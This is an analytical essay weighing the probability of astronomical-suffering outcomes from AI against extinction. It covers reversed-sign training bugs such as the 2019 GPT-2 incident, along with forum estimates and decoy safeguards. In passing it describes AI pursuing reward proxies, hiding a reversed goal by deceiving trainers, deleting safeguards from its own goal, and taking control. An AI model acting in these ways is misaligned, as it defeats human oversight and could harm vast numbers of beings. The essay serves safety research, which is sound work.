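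This reasoning is limited because ten routes can raise the total probability to at most ten times that of the average route. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance, the total is no more than one in a hundred million. If ten independent routes each require five steps, and each step has a 20% chance, the total is about 0.3%. The routes must also be distinct, since listing simulations of aliens and simulations of humans separately does not make suffering more likely.

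The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that ruling out one route to astronomical suffering would not rule out all the others. It says that even if digital minds proved impossible, people could still exploit animals on an industrial scale or live under oppressive governments. Baumann gives the example of spreading wildlife to other planets, which requires neither AI nor artificial sentience. But simulations, suffering subprograms and voiceless digital minds all depend on sentient software. Conflict between AIs could also hurt humans and animals, though threats involving astronomical numbers of victims would be much easier to carry out with digital minds.

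Most of the routes also depend on civilisation, or an AI that replaces it, expanding into space. Animal farming and dictatorship would need a far larger population than Earth's to cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The digital routes might not require travel to other stars. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so capturing much of the Sun's energy might be enough.

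Shared assumptions lower the total probability, and the size of the reduction depends on how much of the doubt is about them. In each row of this table, every route has a 0.1% chance of happening. Where the routes share a condition, none can happen without it, and they are independent of each other once it holds.

| How the ten routes depend on one another | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
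| They are independent | About 1.0% |
| They share a condition with a 10% chance, after which each has a 1% chance | About 0.96% |
| They share a condition with a 1% chance, after which each has a 10% chance | About 0.65% |
| They stand or fall together | 0.1% |

A shared assumption makes a large difference if people doubt the assumption itself, but little if they mostly doubt what happens afterwards. Someone who puts the chance of sentient software at 1% cannot consistently give all the routes that require it a combined probability above 1%, however many there are. Strong evidence that software cannot suffer would rule them all out at once.

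Baumann also counts routes to astronomical suffering that nobody has imagined, just as no medieval scholar could have imagined the atomic bomb. But nobody can say how much probability these routes add, and unforeseen inventions can also prevent suffering, as anaesthesia did.

### Factory farming, war and events without precedent

History provides the best evidence for one of the necessary steps, that those with power will neglect the suffering of those without it. By DiGiovanni's figures, the number of land animals killed for meat each year grew from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Baumann attributes the resulting suffering to technological capacity combined with indifference. The transatlantic slave trade fits the same pattern. Sotala and Gloor note that advances in seafaring made it possible, and that ships carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Daniel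 argues that most wars do not result from evil intent either.

80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that nearly every past society committed atrocities, often without recognising them as such, so it would be suspicious if atrocities had ended thirty years ago. It adds that recent cases show extreme suffering can exist alongside great abundance. In an interview with Sentientism, Baumann rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because of factory farming, and asks why something similar but larger should seem "so crazy".

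These examples show that neglect needs no unusual motive and that growing wealth does not reliably end it. They provide no evidence that software can suffer or that civilisation will spread through space. They also all involve human conduct, and a misaligned AI might behave differently. It might behave worse because, as Sotala and Gloor point out, it might lack the empathy that sometimes restrains people.

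Sotala and Gloor also present Ben West's more hopeful reading of the same history. West describes people as "not evil, just lazy". He argues that they farm animals intensively because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, so they may stop once growing meat from cells becomes cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour in this way. West concedes that the search for efficiency could still lead to great suffering, for example in computer games full of sentient characters. This history therefore suggests that people tolerate suffering when this saves them money or effort, but whether it would do so in an economy of digital minds remains uncertain.

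Even if future societies become kinder and the share of happiness rises, as Baumann expects it may well do, a much larger population could still mean more suffering in total. This supports the case for s-risks in Daniel's sense, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the future will be worse than extinction.

Daniel suggests that s-risks seem absurd to many people at first because, as psychologists have found, people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example. Nobody can recall a cosmic catastrophe, so people may underestimate its probability. The same habit can make a scenario seem more likely than it is when it is told as a vivid story such as Greta's, which is why Baumann keeps his descriptions of individual s-risks short. Both effects are reasons to distrust first impressions, but neither shows how much to correct them, and most unprecedented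 events that people can imagine never happen.

### An AI aligned with flawed values

In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran (2026) argue that AI governance has largely overlooked the risk of intense suffering on a large scale. They divide the danger into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI that is misaligned, and uncontrolled AI that is aligned with flawed values. In the last case, engineers succeed in giving an AI humanity's present values, but no one can control how it acts on them. Because those values do not prioritize preventing suffering, the AI might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to new places, create software that suffers as a by-product, or block moral progress by preserving the current state of affairs.

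Some of the scenarios in the paper's table, such as unemployment and addictive products, are far too small to be s-risks. The paper's main claim is also about neglect, which is not evidence that an outcome is probable. Neglect suggests that few people are trying to prevent such outcomes, which would matter if those outcomes were likely for other reasons.

The aligned case still changes the comparison with extinction, because better alignment should make extinction by a misaligned AI less likely but leaves more futures in which an AI carries out human values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment succeeds with 90% probability, and that the chance of an s-risk is 1% if it succeeds and 5% if it fails. The successful cases then contribute 0.9 percentage points to the total risk and the failures 0.5, so an estimate that counted only misaligned AI would miss most of it.

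There is some evidence that the values guiding AI neglect suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance systematically excludes animals' interests, and that the rare references to animals usually treat them as resources or parts of an ecosystem. Sotala and Gloor give an older example of misplaced priorities from Victorian London, where opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth thought the "lascivious" dreams it might cause were worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from such a society might have gone on withholding pain relief.

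For this to lead to an s-risk, the AI would have to keep those values as its power grew. People also value moral reflection, and their opinions about anaesthesia have changed, so an AI that learned this willingness to reconsider might improve as people have. But DiGiovanni argues that an agent judges its plans by its current goals, so it will usually try to keep those goals from changing. The outcome might then depend on whether the AI's makers had included a willingness to revise moral views among its goals from the start.

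## The view that it is far less likely than extinction

Many people who worry about AI think a serious failure would leave nobody alive to suffer. They expect that an AI with no interest in people would use their land, their energy and eventually their atoms for something else, and would gain nothing by keeping them alive in misery. Someone who thinks this can accept that every step in Daniel's argument is possible and still think astronomical suffering is a hundred or a million times less likely than extinction.

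### Most goals do not involve people

Brian Tomasik expects space colonisation to increase suffering, but he also supplies the main premise of the argument that s-risks are far less likely than extinction. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he describes human values as an extremely narrow subset of all possible values. An AI with a goal picked at random would almost certainly pursue something unrelated to anybody's welfare, such as making paperclips. Cruel goals are also a narrow subset, because they have to refer to people, just as caring goals do. If most possible goals are neither cruel nor caring, most failures should end in extinction.

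A commenter on the LessWrong post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* describes two typical ways for an attempt at alignment to fail. In one, the AI pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its makers wanted. For example, an AI rewarded whenever a person presses a button to show satisfaction might learn to keep the reward signal on without the person. In the other, training produces a "daemon", an optimiser inside the system with an alien goal. The commenter expects both failures to produce a universe without people. People are complicated to specify, so a proxy is unlikely to keep involving them once the AI can satisfy it without them.

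Another participant applies similar reasoning to a world of many AIs competing ruthlessly for resources. Humans would be a burden to any AI that kept them, so competition would soon eliminate them. They would survive only if the AIs had some constraint against wiping them out, and the quality of their lives would depend on that constraint.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that an AI's goal resembles a random draw. In 2014 Bostrom argued that a programmer in a hurry would choose a meaningless goal because it would be easier to write in code. Developers now train their most capable systems on enormous amounts of human writing and reward them for responses that people like. When these systems fail, they tend to pursue something that correlated with reward in training, and this often involves people.

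That makes a goal involving people more likely than a random draw would, but the goal must also require people who can feel. An AI that learned to seek human approval might satisfy that goal with endless recordings of applause, which cannot suffer. The narrow-target argument therefore still gives good reason to doubt that the future will be full of miserable humans, though nobody can calculate the probability by counting possible goals.

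### Whether minds appear when nobody aims for them

A universe without people could still contain suffering if the AIs or their programs could feel. The participants in *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* disagree about how likely that is. The one who expects competition to eliminate humans guesses that moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake) probably won't arise unless someone aims to create them. The other replies that much of the computation in such a world would consist of agents competing to survive, which is roughly how evolution produced animals that feel pain.

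The sceptic answers that the competition would start too late to have this effect. Pain evolved in animals that could not reason about their own survival. A generally intelligent AI could work out that it must survive to achieve its goals and rewrite itself accordingly, so it is unclear what pain would add. Animals also use emotion to signal to one another, but the sceptic sees little use for such signals once humans are gone.

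The sceptic also objects to treating every program with a goal as something that might suffer. A person can try something on a whim, fail and feel no frustration. Evidence that a program pursues a goal is therefore not by itself evidence that it minds failing.

These objections are more convincing for a powerful AI than for the simple programs it might use. A program that controls one machine may be unable to reason about survival, so it might need a simple signal to steer it away from damage. Sotala and Gloor's suggestion that pain is the simplest such signal applies most directly to these programs. But simple programs are also the ones whose capacity to suffer is most doubtful. The sceptic accepts that AIs could become moral patients but sees no positive reason to think it likely, while the other participant is unsure enough about consciousness to give some moral weight to any computation.

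### A calculation from simplicity

A calculation from forum discussions is meant to show that the probability is too small to matter even when the stakes are astronomical. It uses the Solomonoff prior, a formal way of assigning probabilities before looking at any evidence, which gives higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. To apply it, one finds the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis, counts its length in bits (zeros and ones), and halves the probability for each bit. A 10-bit hypothesis gets a probability of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit hypothesis gets about one in a million.

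Suppose that a future full of suffering simulated minds takes at least 200 bits to specify, which is as much information as 25 characters of plain text. Its prior probability is then at most 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. For the stakes, the calculation borrows Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives of a century each. If all of them were miserable, the expected number of miserable lives would be:

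6 × 10⁻⁶¹ × 10⁵⁸ ≈ 0.006

The expected harm is less than a hundredth of one miserable life, and it approaches zero as the description gets longer, because the available matter and energy limit the number of victims. In Pascal's mugging, by contrast, the same preference for short descriptions favoured paying, because the mugger could name a gigantic number in a few symbols.

The result depends heavily on the number of bits. At 180 bits the expected number of miserable lives would be about 6,500, and at 150 bits about seven trillion. The person who chose 200 thought it was probably too low, since an AI would have to know how to build minds and perhaps how to tell whether they were conscious. But there is no general method for finding the shortest program, and its length also depends on the programming language.

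A more serious problem is that a prior leaves out everything people already know. Suppose someone tosses a coin 200 times and writes down the results. That exact sequence had a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ beforehand, yet anyone who reads the list should be almost certain of it. Describing factory farming from scratch would take far more than 200 bits, yet it exists. The world already contains sentient animals, computers and companies trying to build powerful AI, so a forecaster needs to count only the extra bits needed to describe how this world could become one full of suffering.

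Defenders of the calculation can reply that nobody has observed an s-risk, and that speculative arguments about one should hardly move such a low prior. The same reasoning applies to extinction caused by AI, which has not happened either, and a universe of paperclips also takes many bits to describe, so a fair comparison would treat both outcomes alike. Nobody knows how the two compare in bits, but if a future of suffering takes 10 more bits to describe than extinction, given current knowledge, it is about a thousand times less likely, and if it takes 20 more, about a million times less likely.

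The extra description might even be short. A few laws of physics and a suitable starting point produced animals without anyone specifying them, and an AI with a simple goal might likewise create sentient simulations because they were useful. The Solomonoff prior also adds up the probabilities of all the programs that produce an outcome, so a broad category such as "vast suffering" gets more probability than any single way of bringing it about. The calculation is a reason to distrust detailed scenarios, but it cannot support a probability anywhere near 10⁻⁶⁰.

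### If humanity survives, the AI is probably aligned

In a discussion prompted by *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, one commenter thought that if people survive, the most likely scenario is that a single AI has taken control after a near miss and is causing large amounts of suffering. Another disagreed, using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known. If nearly all misaligned AIs kill everyone and aligned ones do not, people's survival is strong evidence that the AI is aligned.

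Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of success, and humanity always survives when it succeeds. If it fails, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving. Then:

- the probability of an aligned world with survivors is 0.30 × 1 = 0.30
- the probability of a misaligned world with survivors is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007
- the misaligned share of all worlds with survivors is 0.007 ÷ (0.30 + 0.007) ≈ 0.023, or about 2%

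The first commenter accepted the rule but disputed the inputs. They thought full alignment was extremely unlikely, and that there was a wide range of outcomes close to it in which an AI would keep people alive but deprive them of something important. The table uses invented inputs to show how much the result depends on them.

| Chance of alignment | Chance of survival if misaligned | Misaligned share of worlds with survivors | Overall chance of a misaligned world with survivors |
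|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 9.9% |

The two commenters argued mostly about the third column, but a comparison with extinction needs the fourth. If humanity has a 1% chance of surviving misalignment, extinction is 99 times as likely as a misaligned world with survivors. That ratio is the same whether the chance of alignment is 30% or 1%, although the third column changes from 2% to 50%. If the chance of surviving misalignment is 10%, extinction is nine times as likely. The comparison therefore depends only on how often a misaligned AI would leave people alive.

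How those people would live also matters. The first commenter argued that human values have many parts, and that losing even one or two could make life bad. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the same forum, argues more hopefully that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity's future going would have no reason to do it badly, within whatever resources it set aside. People might have a tiny share of the universe and no say in the rest, but live well.

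That seems right for an AI that keeps people because it cares about them a little and understands what they need, but it doesn't apply to one that keeps them as hostages or experimental subjects, or that cares about a distorted version of their welfare. If one in ten misaligned worlds with survivors were miserable, the probability of such worlds would be 0.07% based on the table's first row, about a thousandth of the 69.3% for extinction.

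The Bayesian argument covers only worlds in which humans survive, and an s-risk can also follow human extinction.

### Damaged minds

Alignment work aims to steer an AI away from the vast number of possible goals that have nothing to do with minds. Tomasik points out that this makes a near miss more likely, at least until the work is nearly perfect. An AI that cares about minds will probably create more of them than a paperclip maximiser would, and those minds will be more like the beings people sympathise with.

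His example is an AI that people ask to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. It tries to obey, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds creatures with slightly abnormal brains. These creatures might suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia for their whole lives. The AI would not intend to hurt them and might count each one as a success.

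Tomasik considers this example oversimplified. It requires people to ask for a universe full of happy minds, which someone who cared only about preventing suffering would not do. The AI must also be skilled enough to build working minds in astronomical numbers, yet fail to notice or care that they are miserable. A capable AI would presumably learn what people had meant by "happy". The danger is that training might have given it a different goal, which this knowledge would not change.

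People sometimes cause harm in a similar way. Tomasik cites the Buddhist practice of freeing captive animals as an act of mercy. Traders trap birds to sell to people who will release them, and sometimes catch the same birds again. This market would not exist if nobody cared about animals. However, Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes, so the example shows only that such failures happen.

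He also doubts that near misses are the worst kind of failure. An AI that builds damaged minds might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid creating the most extreme agony, such as that of being tortured or eaten alive. A paperclip maximiser would simulate such agony if doing so were useful to it. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and so create very little of it.

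This weakens the narrow-target argument but doesn't reverse it. If developers aim at human values, they are far more likely to land close to them than a random draw would be. But many of the AIs that land close may be harmless or only disappointing. To cause astronomical suffering, such an AI would have to be wrong about welfare in particular and still create huge numbers of minds. An error that made the AI pursue the exact opposite of human values would be worse than one that produced damaged minds, but it would also be more specific.

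### Incentives to avoid suffering

Nearly all creatures try to avoid suffering, and few people want it for its own sake. 80,000 Hours suggests that this asymmetry, together with strong incentives to prevent disaster, might keep the probability of s-risks low. One reason for optimism in *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* is that most people would like the world to be good for the beings in it if this takes little sacrifice, and technology should reduce the sacrifice needed. Groups with cooperative values can also do better than aggressive ones, because their members trust each other and waste less effort on fighting.

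But creatures mainly try to avoid their own suffering. This incentive protects those who have some power over their circumstances, or who matter to someone with power, but it does little for a farmed chicken or a program that cannot complain. 80,000 Hours also notes that it is unclear whether life has continually improved over history.

Creating suffering also uses resources. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could build more of them with the energy it spends on simulating a mind in pain, so it should run such simulations only when they lead to more paperclips than that energy would otherwise produce. This would limit the amount of suffering, but the amount could still be astronomical if enough of these simulations were useful. Gloor points out that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as protecting a single paperclip, would have far more resources to spare for them. The use of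 resources also wouldn't deter an agent whose goal was to create suffering, or one that used suffering as a threat and thought the threat worth the resources.

DiGiovanni suggests an asymmetry in the opposite direction, which 80,000 Hours mentions in a footnote. A terrible future may be simpler to produce than an excellent one, because many moral views agree that widespread extreme suffering is bad but may require a good future to combine several things, such as happiness, justice and beauty. An empty future is simpler still, so this asymmetry does not make terrible futures more likely than empty ones. It matters mainly once an AI is creating or governing minds, because a mistake is then more likely to spoil a good outcome than to create one by accident.

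### A cruel person in control

Arguments about what a misaligned AI would want do not apply to an AI that faithfully obeys a sadist. Many people's preferences now shape society, and *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* describes the combined result as more moderate and more reliably benevolent than a random individual's values. AI could remove that protection by letting one person impose their wishes on everyone else. The post adds that people seem to have valued dominating others for much of history, and that ruthless people may be better at seizing power.

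The Bayesian calculation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that an aligned AI shares humanity's values. An AI that does whatever its owner wants is also aligned, in a narrower sense, and humanity's survival is no evidence that the owner is kind. Suppose the example's 30% chance of alignment is the chance that the AI obeys its owner, and that there is then a 1% chance that the owner uses it to create a future worse than extinction. That adds 0.3 percentage points to the probability of such a future, more than four times the 0.07% from misaligned worlds with miserable survivors. Extinction would still be more than 180 times as likely as the two combined.

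Cruelty on a cosmic scale is also much rarer than cruelty in general. A dictator with almost unlimited wealth could give most people good lives at little cost and torment only personal enemies. That would be an atrocity, but too small to be an s-risk, and if enough other people were happy, the overall outcome might not be worse than extinction. To cause astronomical suffering, the dictator would have to create an astronomical number of victims or leave behind a system that did. Many tyrants have tortured their enemies, but none has had the means to do this, so history doesn't show how many would want to.

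### Which outcomes become less likely

The arguments from people's survival and from incentives mostly concern futures worse than extinction. An AI that kills everyone cannot then torment them, and rulers who prefer happiness will probably create more happy lives than miserable ones. Incentives have far less effect on the total amount of suffering. Even if they prevented the suffering of all but one being in ten billion, a future with 10³⁵ beings would still contain 10²⁵ who suffer, which would be an s-risk in Daniel's sense. To prevent that, incentives would have to work almost perfectly, or the population would have to stay much smaller.

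The claim that sentience does not arise by accident would, if true, rule out suffering among the programs of an indifferent AI. That would remove a major source of s-risks and some futures worse than extinction. It would not rule out suffering caused by people who create digital minds on purpose, spread wild animals to other planets or give an AI an almost correct idea of happiness. The narrow-target argument likewise counts against vast suffering of any kind only if an AI with an unrelated goal would have no use for sentient minds.

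There is a fairly good case for 80,000 Hours' guess that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. A misaligned AI could kill everyone in many ways but would have few reasons to keep people in misery, and a cruel owner would need unusual ambitions as well as control of the AI. The illustrative figures above would make such outcomes tens to a thousand times less likely than extinction. Nobody yet knows enough about what powerful AIs will want, or which programs can feel, to justify a much lower estimate.

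## A test case: software that pursues the reverse of its intended goal

A reversed-sign failure makes an AI minimise what its makers meant it to maximise. If the goal was human welfare and the AI was powerful enough, it could create the worst future it was capable of. A small, harmless version has already happened, and people have since publicly debated numerical estimates of how likely a catastrophic one is.

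### The GPT-2 bug

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a cheerful tone (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Human raters read an excerpt and chose the most positive and happy of four continuations. The researchers used about 5,000 of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which scores text by how much raters would probably like it. They then had GPT-2 write continuations and adjusted it to produce ones that scored higher.

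A language model trained only to raise its score may end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. In a run without any safeguard, where a classifier of product reviews supplied the score, GPT-2 produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2, which already wrote fluent English. Training then maximised

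R = r − βK

where r is the score, K measures how much likelier the new model is than the original to write that text, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty. This makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. Reversing R gives −r + βK, so the penalty for strange text becomes a bonus for it, and the model should descend into gibberish. But the bug had also changed the penalty's sign inside R, making it r + βK. Reversing that gives

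−r − βK

The two errors cancelled out for the penalty but not for the score. So training pushed GPT-2 towards the text raters would like least, while keeping it fluent.

The raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. GPT-2 soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop the line, so that any rater could halt a training run that had gone wrong. In some of the project's runs, raters judged fresh samples during training and typically answered within about half an hour, so such a mechanism could have saved a night's training.

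The result was "maximally bad output", as OpenAI called it, only by the standard of one set of instructions. Obscene continuations of book passages are far from the worst text a language model could write, let alone the worst thing that could happen. But the bug does show that a sign error can make a system pursue the opposite of its purpose without making it less competent. In 2022 a drug-discovery company deliberately made a similar change to see what would happen if its software looked for toxic molecules. Within six hours the software had found one of the most potent known chemical weapons, along with many candidates that it predicted would be deadlier.

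### Two estimates that measure different things

In 2020 a forum user writing as Anirandis asked how likely a bug of this kind was to cause a catastrophe worse than extinction. One participant replied that people would turn the system off, because it would not learn fast enough to stop them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, found this partly convincing. He hadn't estimated the risk beforehand, but in retrospect he would have put it at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. He lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 after reading the argument, with the same margin.

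The participant who had made the argument put the probability that an AI trained from scratch on the opposite of its intended goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed a problem at under one in a million.

The two figures, which differ by at least a factor of 30, refer to different events. Kokotajlo's includes the chance that the bug happens, whereas the other assumes that it has happened. Kokotajlo was also answering a question about fates worse than extinction, while the other participant was estimating the chance of death, which excludes cases where an AI keeps people alive in misery. Still, anyone who thinks a reversed AI is that unlikely to become able to kill everyone should presumably think it equally unlikely to become able to torment everyone.

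The lower figure is also less precise than it looks. The participant said they would have gone lower, except that very small probabilities are "super weird" and call for caution. They added that nobody should act on a one-in-a-million probability chosen out of such caution, because that would be like paying Pascal's mugger. Someone in the thread objected that concern about this bug had a more concrete basis, since it had already occurred at a major AI company.

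### The steps from a bug to a catastrophe

For a sign error to cause astronomical suffering, five things have to happen.

| Step | Reason to think it could happen | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The error gets into an important system | It has happened at OpenAI | Developers know about such errors and can check for them |
| The system still learns | GPT-2 went on writing fluent text | Training on a reversed goal usually teaches a system nothing useful |
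| Nobody notices in time | OpenAI's researchers were asleep | A system that does the opposite of its job is easy to spot |
| The system represents human values well enough to find their opposite | Language models learn a great deal about people from human writing | Almost everything else about the design would have to be right |
| Nobody can stop it | It might gain abilities faster than expected | A system early in its training is probably too weak to resist |

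Although their estimates differed, both participants expected sign errors to happen again and thought people would probably catch them in time. Kokotajlo was less sure that they always would. He suggested that an important AI might learn faster than expected, or that the people in charge might be grossly negligent. Training might also skip the stage at which an AI is misaligned but still too stupid to be dangerous, or an unlucky coincidence might stop people from noticing the error. The other participant thought a reversed system would most likely fail to learn anything, as had happened many times when they made this mistake themselves.

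The risk depends heavily on whether anyone notices the error in time, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. It assumes a 10% chance that a sign error gets into the training of a very powerful AI, a 30% chance that the AI still learns, and a 1% chance that nobody notices in time. It also assumes a 30% chance that the AI represents human values well enough and a 10% chance that nobody can stop it. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 110,000, which is within Kokotajlo's range. If the chance that nobody notices is 0.1% instead, the risk falls to about 1 in 1.1 million.

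Neither participant said much about whether the system would represent human values, although this step determines whether the future is very bad or empty. Another commenter applied the narrow-target argument to this step, reasoning that the probability is near zero because everything about the AI would have to be nearly perfect except the sign of its goal. This argument is strong if the AI's makers write its goal by hand, but weaker if the AI has learned a detailed picture of human likes and dislikes from human writing.

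The same change in how people build AI also weakens the one-in-a-million figure, which was for an AI that starts out knowing nothing. The participant who gave that figure separately considered an AI that already knows a lot about the world and then receives a goal that it interprets literally. They thought a sign error could be dangerous in that case but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. GPT-2 was somewhere between these two cases. It had learned to write from a huge collection of web pages before anyone trained it on raters' choices, which is why it could pursue the reversed goal so fluently. Developers still train their models in this order.

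Whether a reversed AI could hide also depends on when in training the error occurs. A commenter in the forum discussion argued that such an AI could not pretend to be well-behaved during training, because learning to deceive people takes time. Anirandis later credited Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher, with the similar point that such an error would plausibly survive training only if the system were already smart enough to think about concealing it. People would therefore probably notice an error early in training, but they might miss one late in the training of a capable model.

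By then Anirandis had come to think that developers would catch a reversed goal before releasing a system, and worried more about errors made after release. The writer Gwern Branwen gave an example in which a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating every program that reads it, and a system that learns continuously starts making its target measure as bad as possible. Anirandis doubted that a careful company would let one person's mistake do so much damage. The reply was that many organisations have careful staff, automated tests and checking tools, but each of these sometimes fails, and disasters happen when they all fail together. This is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but it doesn't help us choose between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in a million.

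Participants also disagreed somewhat about the remedy. One thought that an extra hour reading the code could have prevented the GPT-2 bug, and that telling AI researchers about the danger would therefore do a lot of good for very little effort. The participant who gave the lower estimate replied that someone would first have to persuade the people writing the code. In this participant's view, warning them about cosmic catastrophes caused by a minus sign might convince them that worries about AI are crazy, and that harm could outweigh the good the warning did.

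### When might caring about suffering backfire?

In an essay for Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this scenario "SignFlip". An AI contains a perfect description of human values, V, but a stray particle or a programmer's mistake makes it maximise −V. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, and points out that error-correcting memory could guard against the particle and independent teams could check each other's work for mistakes. But he gives an example of how a nearly perfect message can do more harm than a garbled one. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's computer staff about a suspicious email. Charles Delavan, one of the staff, meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the attackers got into Podesta's account.

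Tomasik then argues that reversing an AI's goal is more dangerous for some values than for others. The universe contains very few paperclips compared with the number an AI could make, so an AI that accidentally minimised paperclips could not reduce the number by much. The same is true of happiness. Suffering is also rare compared with the amount an AI could create, but people want less of it. An AI meant to minimise suffering could therefore remove only the small amount that would otherwise exist, but it could create almost unlimited amounts if its goal were reversed.

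He illustrates this with a guess that, without an AI that opposes suffering, the future will contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, M. The expected amount is then 10⁻⁶ × M. Suppose that an AI with an explicit goal of preventing suffering would remove all of it if things went well, but has a probability p of a reversed-sign failure in which it creates the maximum. The expected amount is then p × M, so giving the AI this goal increases expected suffering if p is greater than one in a million.

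Kokotajlo's estimate of 1 in 30,000 is about 33 times this threshold. But Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and each of its assumptions can be changed. Let s be the share of possible suffering that the future contains by default, f the fraction of s that the goal would prevent if it worked, and m the share of possible suffering that a reversed AI would create. When m is much larger than s, the goal does more harm than good if p is greater than about f × s ÷ m.

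| Default share (s) | Fraction prevented (f) | Share created by a reversed AI (m) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | All | All | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One millionth | Half | All | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| One millionth | All | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| One thousandth | All | All | 1 in 1,000 |

Kokotajlo's 1 in 30,000 is above the threshold in the top two rows and below it in the other two. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. An indifferent AI that ran enormous numbers of suffering programs could make the default share much larger than a millionth, and then it would be worth accepting more risk to prevent such an AI. A reversed AI might also cause far less than the maximum suffering if it understood suffering poorly or if only part of its goal were reversed.

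The calculation also compares a goal that mentions suffering with one that doesn't. That choice is unusual, since an AI that shares human values will care about suffering to some extent. Tomasik notes that a classical utilitarian goal is no safer in this scenario than one that only opposes suffering, because both have the same worst outcome. Only a goal that counted happiness and ignored suffering would avoid the danger, but there are other reasons why few people would want to give an AI that goal. The calculation leaves out happiness, which for many people is the main reason to want an aligned AI.

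If this scenario is a real possibility, activism could backfire. Tomasik observes that persuading people to care about insects makes it more likely that a reversed AI would fill the universe with tormented ants. He is undecided about whether such effects make concern for suffering harmful overall. He suspects this concern is valuable among people who can study the problem, but is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI's goal. He would rather see research on avoiding near misses, including research on a design principle that Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed.

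### Keeping the design far from the worst outcomes

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* explains Yudkowsky's principle that no simple error should be able to turn an AI's design into one that would produce a fate worse than death. A single misplaced minus sign could turn an AI that maximises a complete description of human values into one that minimises them. Such an AI's goal also identifies the worst possible outcome, which a rival could threaten to bring about.

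Engineers normally accept this kind of closeness. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very similar to one that gives −34, and people just try to prevent the error. Arbital argues that they may have to treat extinction the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. Fates worse than death make up a much smaller set of outcomes, so it should be possible to stay well away from them, and they are so bad that even a tiny reduction in their probability is worthwhile.

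An obvious safeguard is to give the AI a decoy. Its goal becomes V + W, where V stands for human values and, under W, one harmless thing counts as the worst possible event. That thing could be a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it. If the sign of the whole goal is reversed, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. The decoy would also redirect threats, since anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would threaten to make the paper.

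However, a capable AI would have a reason to remove the decoy. Nobody would produce the paper if the AI's goal did not identify it as terrible, so the AI could make that event less likely by leaving W out of the next version of itself. Arbital suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. The designers would then have to weight W carefully, so that the AI makes a small effort to prevent the event without neglecting everything else.

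Anirandis pointed out that even a decoy the AI kept would work only if the error reversed the whole goal. If the error affected only the part describing human values, the goal would become −V + W, and the AI would seek the worst outcomes for people while still avoiding the paper.

Anirandis also passes on an idea from Stuart Armstrong, another AI-safety researcher. Let U be a measure of how good the world is, from 0 to 1, and let X be a trivial feature that the AI can easily set to either 1 or −1. The AI's goal is to maximise X × U, so it sets X to 1 and makes the world as good as possible, for a result of 1. If the sign of the whole goal is reversed, the AI minimises X × U instead, so it sets X to −1 and still makes the world as good as possible, for a result of −1. But this does not protect against an error inside U that makes suffering count as good, and it requires a goal that someone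 can write as a formula.

Arbital's preferred, more thorough solution is never to give early AI systems a full description of human values. Such a system would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign of its goal could still cause disaster, but the goal would not distinguish torture from extinction.

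One reader objected that such an AI would be indifferent between extinction and something worse, and would not help a severely ill person who begged to die. This is a real drawback, but a small one if the AI does only limited tasks and people make the larger decisions. Another reader doubted that anyone could teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate, because people judge freedom from pain by comparing it with pain. Arbital partly anticipates this objection, warning that simple errors might still lead the system to human values indirectly.

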